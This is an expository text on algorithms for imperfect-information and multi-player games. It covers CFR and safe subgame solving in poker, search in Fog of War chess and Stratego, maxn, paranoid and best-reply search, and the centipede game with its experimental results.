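
"Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information" applied counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. Grouping similar hands cut this to 1.65 × 10¹², and two billion iterations of CFR took under 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, a perfect opponent could win only 0.0022 of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, while a player who always folds loses 0.75.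 The figure does not cover opponents who exploit differences between hands that the grouping ignores.

Later versions of CFR converge faster. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so that an option that did badly early on can return quickly, and it gives later rounds more weight in the average. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs with a language model, to rewrite the update rules. Compared with the best human-designed methods, the version it found had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 small games. Its most important feature was leaving the first 500 rounds out of the average. Every test stopped at 1,000 rounds, so the 500-round cut-off may suit those tests better than it suits CFR in general.

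### Searching during a poker game

Researchers essentially solved the whole of two-player limit hold'em, which has about 10¹³ decision points. The no-limit game, in which players choose the size of their bets, has about 10¹⁶¹. A program for the no-limit game solves a simplified version in advance to get a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. During play, it works out a better strategy for the part of the game it has reached. This is the poker equivalent of a chess program's search, and the coin game shows how it can go wrong.

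Suppose the blueprint has the owner play on with ¾ of heads and ½ of tails. The guesser guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which gives the owner 1 and is always a mistake. An owner who knows this strategy can average 0.5. Search makes the guesser's play worse if it makes the obvious assumption that the owner followed the blueprint. Under that assumption, 60% of the coins that reach the guesser are heads, so the best reply is to guess heads every time. An owner who expects this plays on only with tails and averages 0.75.

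A safe method makes no assumption about the owner's past choices. Before the guess, it gives the owner an extra option that exists only in the calculation. The owner can stop and take what their best play against the blueprint would win from that point, which is 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. If the guesser always guessed heads, an owner with tails would refuse the 0.5 and win 1. The guesser's strategy must therefore hold an owner who plays on to at most 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. Guessing heads 50% to 75% of the time and never forfeiting does this. Another safe method, called max-margin, picks the strategy that lowers both amounts, making the smaller reduction as large as possible.

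| Guesser's method | Guesses heads | Owner's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% (forfeits 25%) | 0.5 |
| Assume the owner followed the blueprint | 100% | 0.75 |
| Max-margin | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| Equilibrium of the whole game | 25% | 0 |

Brown and Sandholm improved on these methods by also counting what the opponent gave up to reach the current part of the game. An owner who plays on with heads has turned down 0.5, so the guesser can guess tails more often, which concedes more to an owner with heads and less to one with tails. If the opponent could have entered several parts of the game, the program has to divide the amount turned down between them to avoid counting it more than once.

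The blueprint, including its forfeits, also satisfies the first safe method's conditions, so the program may find no improvement. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, fix this by making the opponent enter every starting position with at least a tiny probability, so that a pointless forfeit always lowers the program's expected payoff. In some cases, this cut exploitability by more than half in standard test games. They also refuted the common belief that max-margin is always the better of the two safe methods. The coin game is consistent with this, since the first method allows guessing heads 50% of the time, which leaves the owner only 0.25.

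Poker programs also have to stop their search before the end of the hand, and one number per position is not enough at the cut-off. The guesser's position is worth −1 to the owner if the owner plays on only with heads, but 0 if the owner plays on with every coin. One solution is an evaluation function whose input includes both players' probabilities of holding each hand. Milec and colleagues describe another, in which each player picks one of a few ready-made strategies for the rest of the game when the search reaches its limit. Each position at the cut-off then becomes a small table game with simultaneous choices. Pluribus, a 2019 program for six-player poker, used this idea.

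In 2017, Libratus, a program by Brown and Sandholm, became the first to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. It recomputed its strategy repeatedly during each hand. When an opponent bet an amount missing from its precomputed strategy, Libratus could add that exact bet to the calculation, whereas earlier programs rounded it to an amount they already included. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Libratus made bets much larger than the pot, which top players did not use at the time.

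A newer program, GTO Wizard AI, also computes its strategy as it plays. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Strong professionals usually win about 5. In March 2026 it also played 5,000 hands against each of several language models. The best of them, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands. GPT-4 had lost 136, and a player who folds every hand loses about 65.

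GPT-5.3 re-raised before the shared cards appeared only when it held its best hands, so an observant opponent would know what a re-raise meant. The benchmark barely penalises this because GTO Wizard AI plays close to an equilibrium and does not adapt. Against an equilibrium, a player loses nothing by using the right options in the wrong proportions, just as any fixed choice in rock, paper, scissors breaks even on average against a random player. GPT-5.3's loss to an opponent who looked for patterns would probably be larger than 16.

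### Beyond poker

The safe methods start from every combination of hidden cards or pieces that the public information allows. Two-player hold'em has at most about 1.6 million of these combinations. Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to and win by capturing the king, can have 10¹⁸. The number can be this large because a player has to consider what the opponent thinks is possible, what the opponent thinks the player thinks is possible, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) show two seemingly unrelated positions linked by nine such steps in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*.

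Their program, Obscuro, keeps only the first few steps. On each turn it works as follows.

1. It lists every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and draws a few hundred at random.
2. It adds these to the tree from its previous turn, and removes any position that it knows the opponent knows it has ruled out.
3. It runs a fast form of CFR on this tree while extending the most relevant lines. Stockfish evaluates the new positions as if both players could see the whole board.
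4. When its time runs out, it chooses at random among at most three moves, and often plays a single move.

The second step can remove positions that matter, so Obscuro lacks a guarantee like that of the safe poker methods. It still won 97 of 100 games against people of varied strength and beat the top-ranked player 16–4. The limit on randomness in the last step helped, since Obscuro scored 70.2% against a copy of itself without the limit. Equilibrium play needs mixed strategies, but a search that runs for only seconds probably leaves some weight on moves that a longer search would reject.

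Stratego has far more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and DeepMind's expensive attempt of 2022 did not reach the level of the best human players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a program called Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars. One of its neural networks proposes moves and evaluates positions, and another predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements from the second network and plays each candidate move forward up to 40 plies, with its own network moving for both sides. It then shifts its move probabilities a limited distance towards the moves that did best. The limit matters because the predictions rest on the assumption that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would. The same assumption made the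 guesser in the coin game easy to exploit, and a program that simply played the best-scoring move would have the same weakness.

The Stratego program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. These results against humans are strong, but they are a less demanding test than training an adversary against a fixed copy of the program, which is how researchers exposed KataGo's blind spot.

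Kubicek and colleagues proved a limit on how much harm a restrained search can do. Suppose the starting strategy has exploitability ε, the largest score in the game is *R*, and a penalty of strength η discourages moves away from the starting strategy. If the program re-solves the whole game under that penalty, the exploitability of the result is at most

ε + *R*√(4ε/η).

With ε = 0.01 and *R* and η equal to 1, the limit is 0.21, so it is reassuring only if the starting strategy is very close to perfect. The limit is also weaker when the program re-solves only part of the game. In Battleship, a program that trained further during play won more than 80% of its games against an opponent that did not.

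In Generals.io, two players spread armies over a map that each sees only in part, and both move simultaneously every half-second. A player can choose among up to 23 × 23 squares with nine options for each, so a table pairing both players' choices for one turn could have more than 22 million entries, although most of the moves are illegal at any given moment. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, solved no tables and used no search. Their network played against itself for seven days on four graphics processors, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. It came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than its latest version. This resembles CFR, where the average strategy approaches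 equilibrium and the latest one may not, but averaging a network's parameters is different from averaging its strategies and has no comparable guarantee.

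## What changes with three or more players?

Minimax needs only one score for each position, but with three players one score isn't enough. If player 1 gets 4 of 10 points, the other two could divide the remaining 6 in many ways, and each wants the larger share.

### One score for each player

Luckhardt and Irani (1986), in *An Algorithmic Solution of N-Person Games*, extended minimax to any number of players with a procedure called maxⁿ. Each leaf holds a list of scores, one for each player. At each position above the leaves, the player to move picks the child with the highest score for that player, and that child's whole list passes up the tree. In a two-player zero-sum game, maxⁿ is the same as minimax.

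Suppose three players are dividing 10 points. Player 1 can play R, which ends the game, or L, which gives player 2 a choice.

```
Player 1 to move
  R: (4, 3, 3)
  L: player 2 to move
       a: (6, 2, 2)
       b: (1, 2, 7)
```

Player 2 gets 2 points from either a or b. If player 2 picks a, L is worth 6 to player 1, who should play it. If player 2 picks b, L is worth only 1 and player 1 should play R. In a two-player zero-sum game, the way MIN breaks a tie can't change MAX's best move, because a tie for MIN is also a tie for MAX.

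How players break ties in maxⁿ can affect their scores. Luckhardt and Irani proved that maxⁿ finds an equilibrium however it breaks ties, and concluded that the choice does not matter, but players choose separately and may follow different equilibria. In the example, one equilibrium is L followed by a. In another, player 1 plays R because player 2 plans to answer L with b. If player 1 follows the first and player 2 follows the second, player 1 plays L and gets 1 point, when R would have given 4. Sturtevant (2003) proved in *Multi-Player Games* that if a program guesses another player's tie-breaking wrongly, its estimate of its own score can be wrong by any amount.

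Each player can still guarantee a minimum score. Player 1 can secure 4 points by playing R, and players 2 and 3 can each secure 2. These guarantees add up to only 8 of the 10 points, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game the guarantees meet at a single value. The result therefore also depends on the combination of choices the players make.

Sturtevant gives an example from Hearts, a card game in which players try to avoid points and the queen of spades costs 13. Each player has two cards left:

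- Player 1 has the ace of spades and the three of clubs.
- Player 2 has the king and queen of spades.
- Player 3 has the eight and five of clubs.

Player 2 will take no points whatever happens. If player 1 leads the ace, player 2 can drop the queen on it, which gives player 1 thirteen points, or play the king and leave the queen for player 3. If player 1 leads the three of clubs, player 3 will certainly take the queen. A maxⁿ program that predicts player 2 will play the king gives the two leads the same score.

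One remedy is to assume that the others break ties in whatever way is worst for player 1. That makes L worth 1 in the first example, so the program plays R. But it doesn't help with near-ties. If b were (1, 1.9, 7.1), maxⁿ would predict a, although choosing b would lower player 2's score by only a tenth of a point. Player 2 might do that by mistake, out of spite or in return for a favour from player 3.

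Luckhardt and Irani also considered coalitions, groups of players with a binding agreement to act together. The program treats each coalition as one player who wants the highest combined score. Which coalition forms can change the right move in the example:

- Players 2 and 3 would together get 9 points from b and 4 from a, so player 1 should play R.
- Players 1 and 2 would together get 8 points from L followed by a, and 7 from R. They should choose L, although player 2 would want compensation for getting 2 points instead of 3.
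- Players 1 and 3 would together get 8 points from L whatever player 2 does, so they should also choose L.

The method requires the program to know the coalitions in advance.

### Why deep pruning fails

Alpha-beta can't skip branches in a three-player game unless the scores have limits, because otherwise a high score for one player doesn't limit the others' scores. *Multi-player alpha-beta pruning* (Korf, 1991) therefore assumes that no score is below zero and that the scores at any position add up to no more than a fixed total. Suppose the total is 10 and player 1 can get 4 from one move. If player 2 can get 7 by replying to a different move, player 1 can get at most 3 from that move, so the program can skip player 2's other replies to it. Korf calls this shallow pruning, because it compares a player's options with those of the player who moved just before.

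Two-player alpha-beta also prunes using limits from further up the tree, which is called deep pruning. Korf showed that this can give the wrong answer with three players. In this version of the example, the total is 9.

```
Player 1 to move
  A: (5, 2, 2)
  B: player 2 to move
       C: player 3 to move
            first option:  (2, 2, 5)
            second option: not yet examined
       D: (6, 1, 2)
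```

Player 3 can get at least 5 points at C, so player 1 can get at most 4 there, which is less than A offers. Play will never reach C if player 1 chooses well, but the search can't safely skip the second option, because its scores can still change player 1's best move.

| Second option | Player 3 at C | Player 2 at B | Player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 4) | Takes the first option | Picks C, for 2 points instead of 1 | Plays A, for 5 points instead of 2 |
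| (3, 0, 6) | Takes the second option | Picks D, for 1 point instead of 0 | Plays B, for 6 points instead of 5 |

In a two-player game, a limit on MAX's score at C would be enough, because both players' choices depend only on that score. Here player 2's choice depends on player 2's own share, which a limit on player 1's score does not determine.

With ideal move ordering and 30 moves per position, shallow pruning reduces the effective branching factor to about 5.9, close to alpha-beta's 5.5. However, Korf found that on average it does not reduce the branching factor in large trees. Shallow pruning works only when two players' scores add up to the total, which is rare when three or more players share it. Korf also proved that no method that examines positions in a fixed order and never goes back can skip more positions than shallow pruning.

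Sturtevant, in *Last-Branch and Speculative Pruning Algorithms for Maxn*, got around this limit by letting the program return to branches it had skipped. If player 1 is sure of 5 points out of 10, player 2 of 3 and player 3 of 2, no unexamined position can be better for all three. The program therefore skips the rest of the branch, and returns to it only if a later result shows that it could have mattered. With ideal ordering, this method reduces a branching factor of 30 to about 11 in a three-player game. In six-ply searches of Chinese Checkers, a race game for up to six players, it cut the average number of positions from 1.2 million to about 100,000.

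### Paranoid and best-reply search

*On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant and Korf, 2000) discusses a simpler approach, paranoid search, which treats all the other players as a single opponent who wants player 1 to do badly. That opponent would answer L with b, so player 1 plays R. Because the game now has only two sides, the program can use full alpha-beta pruning. If the search reaches the end of the game, the minimax guarantee also holds again, even if the other players do conspire.

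Paranoid search still has to check every combination of the opponents' moves against player 1's plan. With three players and 30 moves per position, a six-ply tree has 729 million leaves. If the program searches moves in the ideal order, it has to evaluate only 30⁴ + 30² − 1 = 810,899 of them.

Paranoid search usually fails by being too cautious. Sturtevant describes a Hearts hand in which player 1 would normally take no points. Player 2 could make player 1 take 6, but only by taking the queen of spades and its 13 points. A paranoid program playing as player 1 would rather choose a line that gives it exactly 5 points, although hardly any opponent would take 13 points just to give another player 6.

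Searching deeper can make this worse, since one player can rarely beat all the others together. In three-player Rolit, a version of Othello for up to four players, neither of the first two players can gain anything on a 6×6 board if the others cooperate against them. A paranoid program in either position that searched to the end would rate all its moves as equally hopeless.

In *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games*, Schadd and Winands proposed a compromise in which only one opponent moves between player 1's turns. The program lists every opponent's moves, picks the move that hurts player 1 most and makes the other opponents pass. This assumes that only one opponent attacks at a time. In the example with L and R, this also leads to R, because player 2 is the only opponent with a move.

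Best-reply search takes much less computation than paranoid search because it replaces two plies of opposing moves with one. It covers the same six plies with as few as 60² + 30² − 1 = 4,499 leaves, so it looks further ahead at player 1's own moves. In six-player Chinese Checkers with five seconds per move, both methods searched about five plies, but those plies included three moves by player 1 in best-reply search and only one in paranoid search.

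The main weakness of best-reply search (BRS) is that making players pass can produce positions that the rules don't allow. Schadd and Winands rule out using it for Hearts because the players would end up with different numbers of cards. BRS can also miss an attack that needs moves from two opponents. A later version, BRS+, avoids the illegal positions by having the other opponents play a plausible move instead of passing.

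### Which method plays best?

Sturtevant and Korf counted the positions searched in 200 trees, each 15 plies deep, from the three-player card game Sergeant Major. Shallow pruning examined about a hundredth as many positions as plain maxⁿ. Adding limits based on tricks already won, which a player cannot lose, cut the number by a further factor of 19. Paranoid search examined a third as many positions as this combination, and adding the same kind of limits to it cut the number by another factor of 12. These counts don't show which method wins more games, because a faster search may predict the opponents' play less accurately.

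In *An Overview of Search Techniques in Multi-Player Games*, Nijssen and Winands ran matches of at least 1,000 games in Chinese Checkers, Rolit, the stacking game Focus and the tile-laying game Blokus, at three time limits. They also tested Monte Carlo tree search with the maxⁿ rule, in which each player favours the moves that have won most often for that player. The table shows the results at five seconds per move. The first three percentages come from games between those three methods, and the last comes from separate games between Monte Carlo search and best-reply search.

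| Game | Players | maxⁿ | Paranoid | Best-reply | Monte Carlo against best-reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Checkers | 3 | 0% | 26% | 74% | 60% |
| Chinese Checkers | 4 | 4% | 19% | 77% | 72% |
| Chinese Checkers | 6 | 24% | 11% | 65% | 90% |
| Focus | 3 | 4% | 31% | 65% | 28% |
| Focus | 4 | 7% | 29% | 64% | 42% |
| Rolit | 3 | 0.3% | 67% | 33% | 94% |
| Rolit | 4 | 11% | 41% | 48% | 89% |
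| Blokus | 4 | 12% | 21% | 67% | 84% |

Best-reply search was usually stronger than maxⁿ and paranoid search, but it lost clearly to paranoid search in three-player Rolit. Monte Carlo search beat best-reply search in three of the four games, but only when it had enough time per move. At a quarter of a second per move, best-reply search won 78% of the three-player Chinese Checkers games. The maxⁿ program used only shallow pruning, so maxⁿ may do better with Sturtevant's later method than these results suggest.

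In *Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games*, Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus argued that no single assumption about opponents suits a whole game. Their program, MP-Mix, uses paranoid search when it is well ahead, since the others then have reason to attack it. When another player is well ahead, it picks moves that hurt the leader, and otherwise it uses maxⁿ. They tested it in Hearts against three maxⁿ players, limiting each search to 50,000 positions and running 500 tournaments for each version. MP-Mix won 32% of the tournaments, while a maxⁿ program in the same seat won about 23% and a paranoid one just over 20%. A version that attacked leaders but never defended won only 16%, because it weakened its own position to make attacks that helped the other two players as much as itself.

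In the board game Risk, two MP-Mix players played against two maxⁿ and two paranoid players for 750 games at each setting. MP-Mix won 43% at its best setting, compared with 30% for paranoid and 27% for maxⁿ. Zuckerman and colleagues suggest that switching strategies helps more in Risk because players there can affect one another more. A player's choice of move could change an opponent's evaluation in about 85% of positions in Risk, but only about 35% in Hearts. Two kinds of game are too few to test this explanation properly.

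In *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games*, Cohen-Solal (April 2026) compared the main methods and a new one of his own on eight games, with ten seconds per move and neural networks as evaluation functions. The new method extends unbounded minimax by replacing its maxima and minima with the maxⁿ rule. Each program played 2,700 or 3,600 games against opponents that all used ordinary maxⁿ. Scores run from −100 for losing every game to 100 for winning every game, so without draws a program no better than its opponents would score about −33 with three players and −50 with four.

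The new method averaged −16 when it played the move it had selected most often during the search. Ordinary maxⁿ, paranoid search and BRS+ all averaged about −33. The new method was best or tied for best in seven of the eight games, and paranoid search did best in the eighth, Blokus. In a four-player version of Othello, paranoid search scored −81 and maxⁿ scored −48. Monte Carlo search with random games averaged −71 but did best in a four-player version of Amazons, where Cohen-Solal thinks the neural networks had learned little.

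These results favour maxⁿ more than the earlier ones did, partly because of the test's design. The networks learned from games played with a maxⁿ search, and every opponent chose moves by maxⁿ, as the new method predicts they will. Cohen-Solal's method is the best default when a good evaluation function is available, but no method has won in every game, at every time limit and against every field of opponents. Sturtevant and Bowling argue that with more than two players, a program needs an opponent model to play well against unfamiliar opponents.

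### Six-player poker

Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* explains that earlier successes in poker and similar games came from estimating an equilibrium. In six-player poker, following an equilibrium no longer protects a player from losing on average, because one opponent can change strategy without doing worse and shift winnings from a second player to a third. Nobody has an efficient general method for computing even an approximate equilibrium in games with three or more players and hidden cards.

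Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University nevertheless built a program, Pluribus, that beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. It learned a blueprint strategy by playing against copies of itself with a form of CFR, then searched for better moves during each hand. Training cost less than $150 at cloud-computing prices. The proof that CFR approaches optimal play assumes two players, with one's loss equal to the other's gain, so it does not cover six-player poker.

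According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time, who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It won about 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, which Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* calls a very high rate. In a second test, the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, which won 3.2 big blinds per hundred hands.

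Noam Brown, one of the developers, said that Pluribus won even when the players had time to study its strategy and adapt. But each professional played alone, and the matches did not test Pluribus against opponents who cooperated or an adversary trained to beat it. Poker's rules forbid cooperation, so the lack of a guarantee against coalitions matters less there than in Risk, where ganging up on the leader is a normal part of the game.

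## What changes when the players' interests are only partly opposed?

Even a two-player game needs a separate score for each player if one can gain without the other losing. Two firms in a price war can both lose money, and two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash.

Here is the nine-leaf tree with a second score at each leaf. The first number is MAX's score, as before, and the second is the opponent's.

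| MAX plays | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2 | 5, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 2, 1 | 9, 3 | 9, 0 |
| C | 1, 2 | 4, 1 | 8, 0 |

The opponent now wants a high second number and doesn't care about the first, so the name MIN no longer fits. The opponent would answer A with reply 1, B with reply 2 and C with reply 1. MAX can therefore expect 3 from A, 9 from B and 1 from C, and plays B. Minimax doesn't use the second numbers, so it still chooses A, which gives MAX 3.

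With two players, maxⁿ is backward induction with a separate score for each player. The pair of plans it produces is still a subgame perfect equilibrium, so from any position, neither player can gain by changing only their own plan. But different equilibria can now give MAX different results, because moves that are equally good for the opponent may not be equally good for MAX.

Alpha-beta pruning is unsafe here, since it would stop at the 2 under B and skip the reply that the opponent would actually choose.

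### A prediction without a guarantee

When the players' scores are fully opposed, the minimax value is both the score MAX can guarantee and the score predicted under perfect play. In the new tree, MAX can guarantee 3 by playing A, but the predicted score is 9, from playing B. If MAX plays B and the prediction is wrong, MAX may get only 2.

MAX now has to weigh the chance of being wrong about the opponent's reply. If the opponent would answer B with reply 1 with probability *q* and otherwise with reply 2, B is worth 9 − 7*q* on average, which is more than the guaranteed 3 when *q* is below 6/7. MAX also has to know what the opponent wants, whereas the guarantee depends only on MAX's own scores.

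The opponent can guarantee 2 points by giving the best reply to whatever MAX plays. If MAX plays B and the opponent gives reply 2, both players beat their guarantees, as MAX gets 9 points instead of 3 and the opponent gets 3 instead of 2. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where one player can beat the minimax value only at the other's expense.

### Threats

In a zero-sum game, no reply can be worse for both players than another. Here, reply 1 to B leaves MAX 7 points worse off and the opponent 2 points worse off than reply 2. Minimax rejects B because of reply 1, but backward induction ignores that reply, since the opponent would have no reason to choose it.

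The difference matters when one player would like the other to fear such a reply. Robert Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981) describes a game in which the first player can stop at once, which gives the first player *x* dollars and the second *y* dollars. If the first player continues, the second chooses whether both get nothing or the first gets $1 million and the second gets $1.

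Suppose *y* is $5. The second player would like the first to stop, and might threaten to leave both with nothing if the first goes on. If the first player believes the threat, stopping is the best response for any *x* above zero. These two plans are in equilibrium because the second player never has to carry out the threat. But they are not subgame perfect, because once the first player has gone on, carrying out the threat would cost the second player $1, so the threat is not credible. Under backward induction, the first player therefore goes on whenever *x* is below $1 million, whereas under minimax the first player stops whenever *x* is above zero.

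A threat becomes credible if the player who makes it removes the reason to back down. The second player could sign a contract that makes them pay a stranger $10 if they choose the million-dollar outcome. That outcome would then cost the second player $9 overall, so the first player should stop.

Rosenthal asked people what value of *x* would make them indifferent between stopping and going on. Even when he described the second player as very sensible and permanently anonymous, the answer was always below $1 million. He concluded that when the stakes are high, people do not fully rely on another person to act in his or her own interest. He recommended that the first player treat the second player's choice as a chance event and estimate its probability. If only the money matters, going on beats a certain $100,000 when the chance of a sensible reply is above 10%, and beats a certain $900,000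 when it is above 90%.

Repetition can also make a threat more effective. In a game that Rosenthal took from Reinhard Selten, a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain gets 5 and the rival gets 1. If the rival enters, the chain can cooperate, in which case each gets 2, or start a price war, in which case each gets 0.

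In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it would cooperate with a rival that entered, and the rival enters. The rival in town 19 can work out that a price war there would not deter the last rival, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 rivals enter, and the chain ends with 40 points, compared with 100 if they had all stayed out.

Selten thought the threat would work in practice until late in the game, and the payoffs show why. A price war lowers the chain's payoff by 2 points, and each later rival it keeps out adds 3. In the first town, a price war is worthwhile if it raises the chance that each of the 19 later rivals stays out by about 3.5 percentage points. In town 19, it has to raise the last rival's chance of staying out by 67 percentage points. If the rivals have any doubt that the chain will always cooperate, early price wars can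 be worthwhile, which justifies the doubt.

### The centipede game

Rosenthal's paper also introduced a game that later became the standard test of backward induction. Ken Binmore named it the centipede after a version with 100 moves. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. Whoever stops takes the larger share of a sum of money that grows each time someone passes. In the six-move version most common in experiments, the payoffs in dollars are as follows.

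| Game ends | Who stops | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | Player 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Move 2 | Player 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Move 3 | Player 1 | 16 | 4 |
| Move 4 | Player 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Move 5 | Player 1 | 64 | 16 |
| Move 6 | Player 2 | 32 | 128 |
| After move 6 | Nobody | 256 | 64 |

At move 6, player 2 should stop and take $128, since passing would bring only $64. Player 1 should therefore stop at move 5 and take $64, since passing would bring only $32. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so player 1 stops at once and the players get $4 and $1. Player 1 also stops at once under minimax, because $4 is the most player 1 can guarantee. Each player gets only the amount they could guarantee, although each would have received 64 times as much if both had passed at every move.

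The prediction is fragile because a player who passes risks little and may gain a lot. Compared with stopping, passing at any of the first five moves gets a player half as much if the other player then stops, and four times as much if the other player passes. At the first four moves, the player has to stop on their next turn to collect the larger amount. Passing is therefore better on average if the other player has more than a 1/7 chance (about 14%) of passing.

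Rosenthal did a similar calculation for his original ten-move version, where the payoffs rise by fixed amounts. He assumed that a player's probability of picking the better option is 50% when the options are equal and grows with the difference in value. At the last move, player 2 gets 11 for stopping and 10 for passing, and so stops with a probability of 90%. Passing one move earlier is then worth 7.3 to player 1, compared with 8 for stopping, so player 1 stops with a probability of 78%. At the move before that, stopping is still better for player 2, at 9 compared with about 8.7, but the probability of stopping falls to about 64%. Further back, passing becomes the better choice, and its probability reaches 100% before the calculation gets back to the first move, so small doubts about the end of the game reverse the solution at the start.

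### Does rationality require stopping at once?

Rosenthal's players expect mistakes, whereas Robert Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) assumes that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that under this assumption, players in a game with perfect information reach the backward-induction outcome. In the centipede game, this means the first player stops at once.

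1. Player 2 is rational, so would stop at move 6.
2. Player 1 knows that player 2 is rational, so would stop at move 5.
3. Player 2 knows that player 1 knows this, so would stop at move 4.
4. Each earlier move needs one more layer of knowledge, until player 1 stops at move 1.

The objection is that if player 1 passes at move 1, player 2 has seen evidence that one of the argument's assumptions is false, because the argument implies that a rational player 1 would have stopped. Player 1 may be irrational, or may not believe that player 2 is rational. Player 2 then has no reason to keep expecting player 1 to stop at move 3, and should also pass if the chance of another pass is more than 14%. A rational player 1 who foresees this has a good reason to pass at move 1, although the argument assumed that only an irrational player would.

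Several theorists developed this objection. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore argued that rational players need not follow their backward-induction plans once someone has departed from them. In *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (1995), Philip Reny argued that departing from subgame perfect play can be rational even if everyone initially believes in everyone's rationality. He also showed that this shared belief cannot survive every possible course of play. Cristina Bicchieri drew a different conclusion in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge*, arguing that common knowledge of rationality makes the theory contradict itself at some point in the game, and that backward induction doesn't need it. In the six-move centipede, for example, five layers of knowledge are enough.

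Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, answered with a second proof that does not depend on what players would do at positions they never reach. It assumes only that, at the start, the players commonly know that everyone will choose rationally whenever they actually have to move. If the last move they could reach under this assumption came after the first, the player moving just before it would know that the game would end there, and would earn more by stopping one move sooner. A rational player would therefore stop, so the players could not reach the later move. The last move they can reach must be the first.

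The second proof is sound, but it does not settle what player 2 should do after a pass, because under its assumption a pass never happens. Aumann shows what follows if the players are certain of each other's rationality, and the critics show that a pass would destroy that certainty. These positions are compatible, and in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) Binmore later accepted that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is given a suitable meaning. The critics' point is more useful to someone playing the game, since real players are never certain in this sense.

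### What people do

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first centipede experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). Students at Caltech and Pasadena City College played for real money over a computer network. In the basic four-move version, the first player could take 40 cents and leave the other player 10. According to EconPort, an online library of economics experiments, the first player took the money at once in 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of four-move games with higher payoffs. A 1994 article in Caltech's magazine reports that only one of the 138 participants took the money at every opportunity, and that nine passed at the last of four moves, where passing is certain to lose the player money.

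McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results by supposing that each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an altruist who passes out of generosity. Selfish players then also have a reason to pass early, because the other player may take them for altruists and keep the game going. The chance of an early pass can therefore be much higher than the share of altruists. Selfish players gain less from this pretence as the game nears its end, and in the experiment the chance of stopping did rise with every move.

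Chess players seemed a good test of whether the students had failed to reason backwards. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked players play the centipede game once, and 69% stopped at the first move. The data cover 211 pairs at tournaments in Spain, and causal-methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) analyses them for a statistics course.

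| First player | Number | Stopped at move 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 26 | 100% |
| International Masters | 29 | 76% |
| Federation Masters | 15 | 73% |
| University students | – | 7.5% |

The working-paper version of *Field Centipedes* also reports a ten-round laboratory experiment with chess players and students. Chess players facing each other soon settled on stopping at once, while students facing each other did not. When students faced chess players, the backward-induction outcome became ten times as common. The students' ability to reason backwards had presumably not changed, so the increase suggests they were responding to whom they were playing.

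Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, followed the tournament design closely and got nearly the opposite result. They recruited 206 chess players at two American tournaments in 2008 and had each pair play from separate rooms by instant message. Only 3.9% of first players stopped on their first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters did.

| Move | Games that reached it | Share that stopped there |
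|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 98 | 10.2% |
| 3 | 88 | 19.3% |
| 4 | 71 | 35.2% |
| 5 | 46 | 58.7% |
| 6 | 19 | 63.2% |

After every pass, the chance that the other player would also pass was at least 37%, far above the 14% needed to make passing worthwhile. First players who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average, instead of the $4 they could have taken. Passing was a mistake only at move 6, where 7 of 19 players passed and gave up $64 each.

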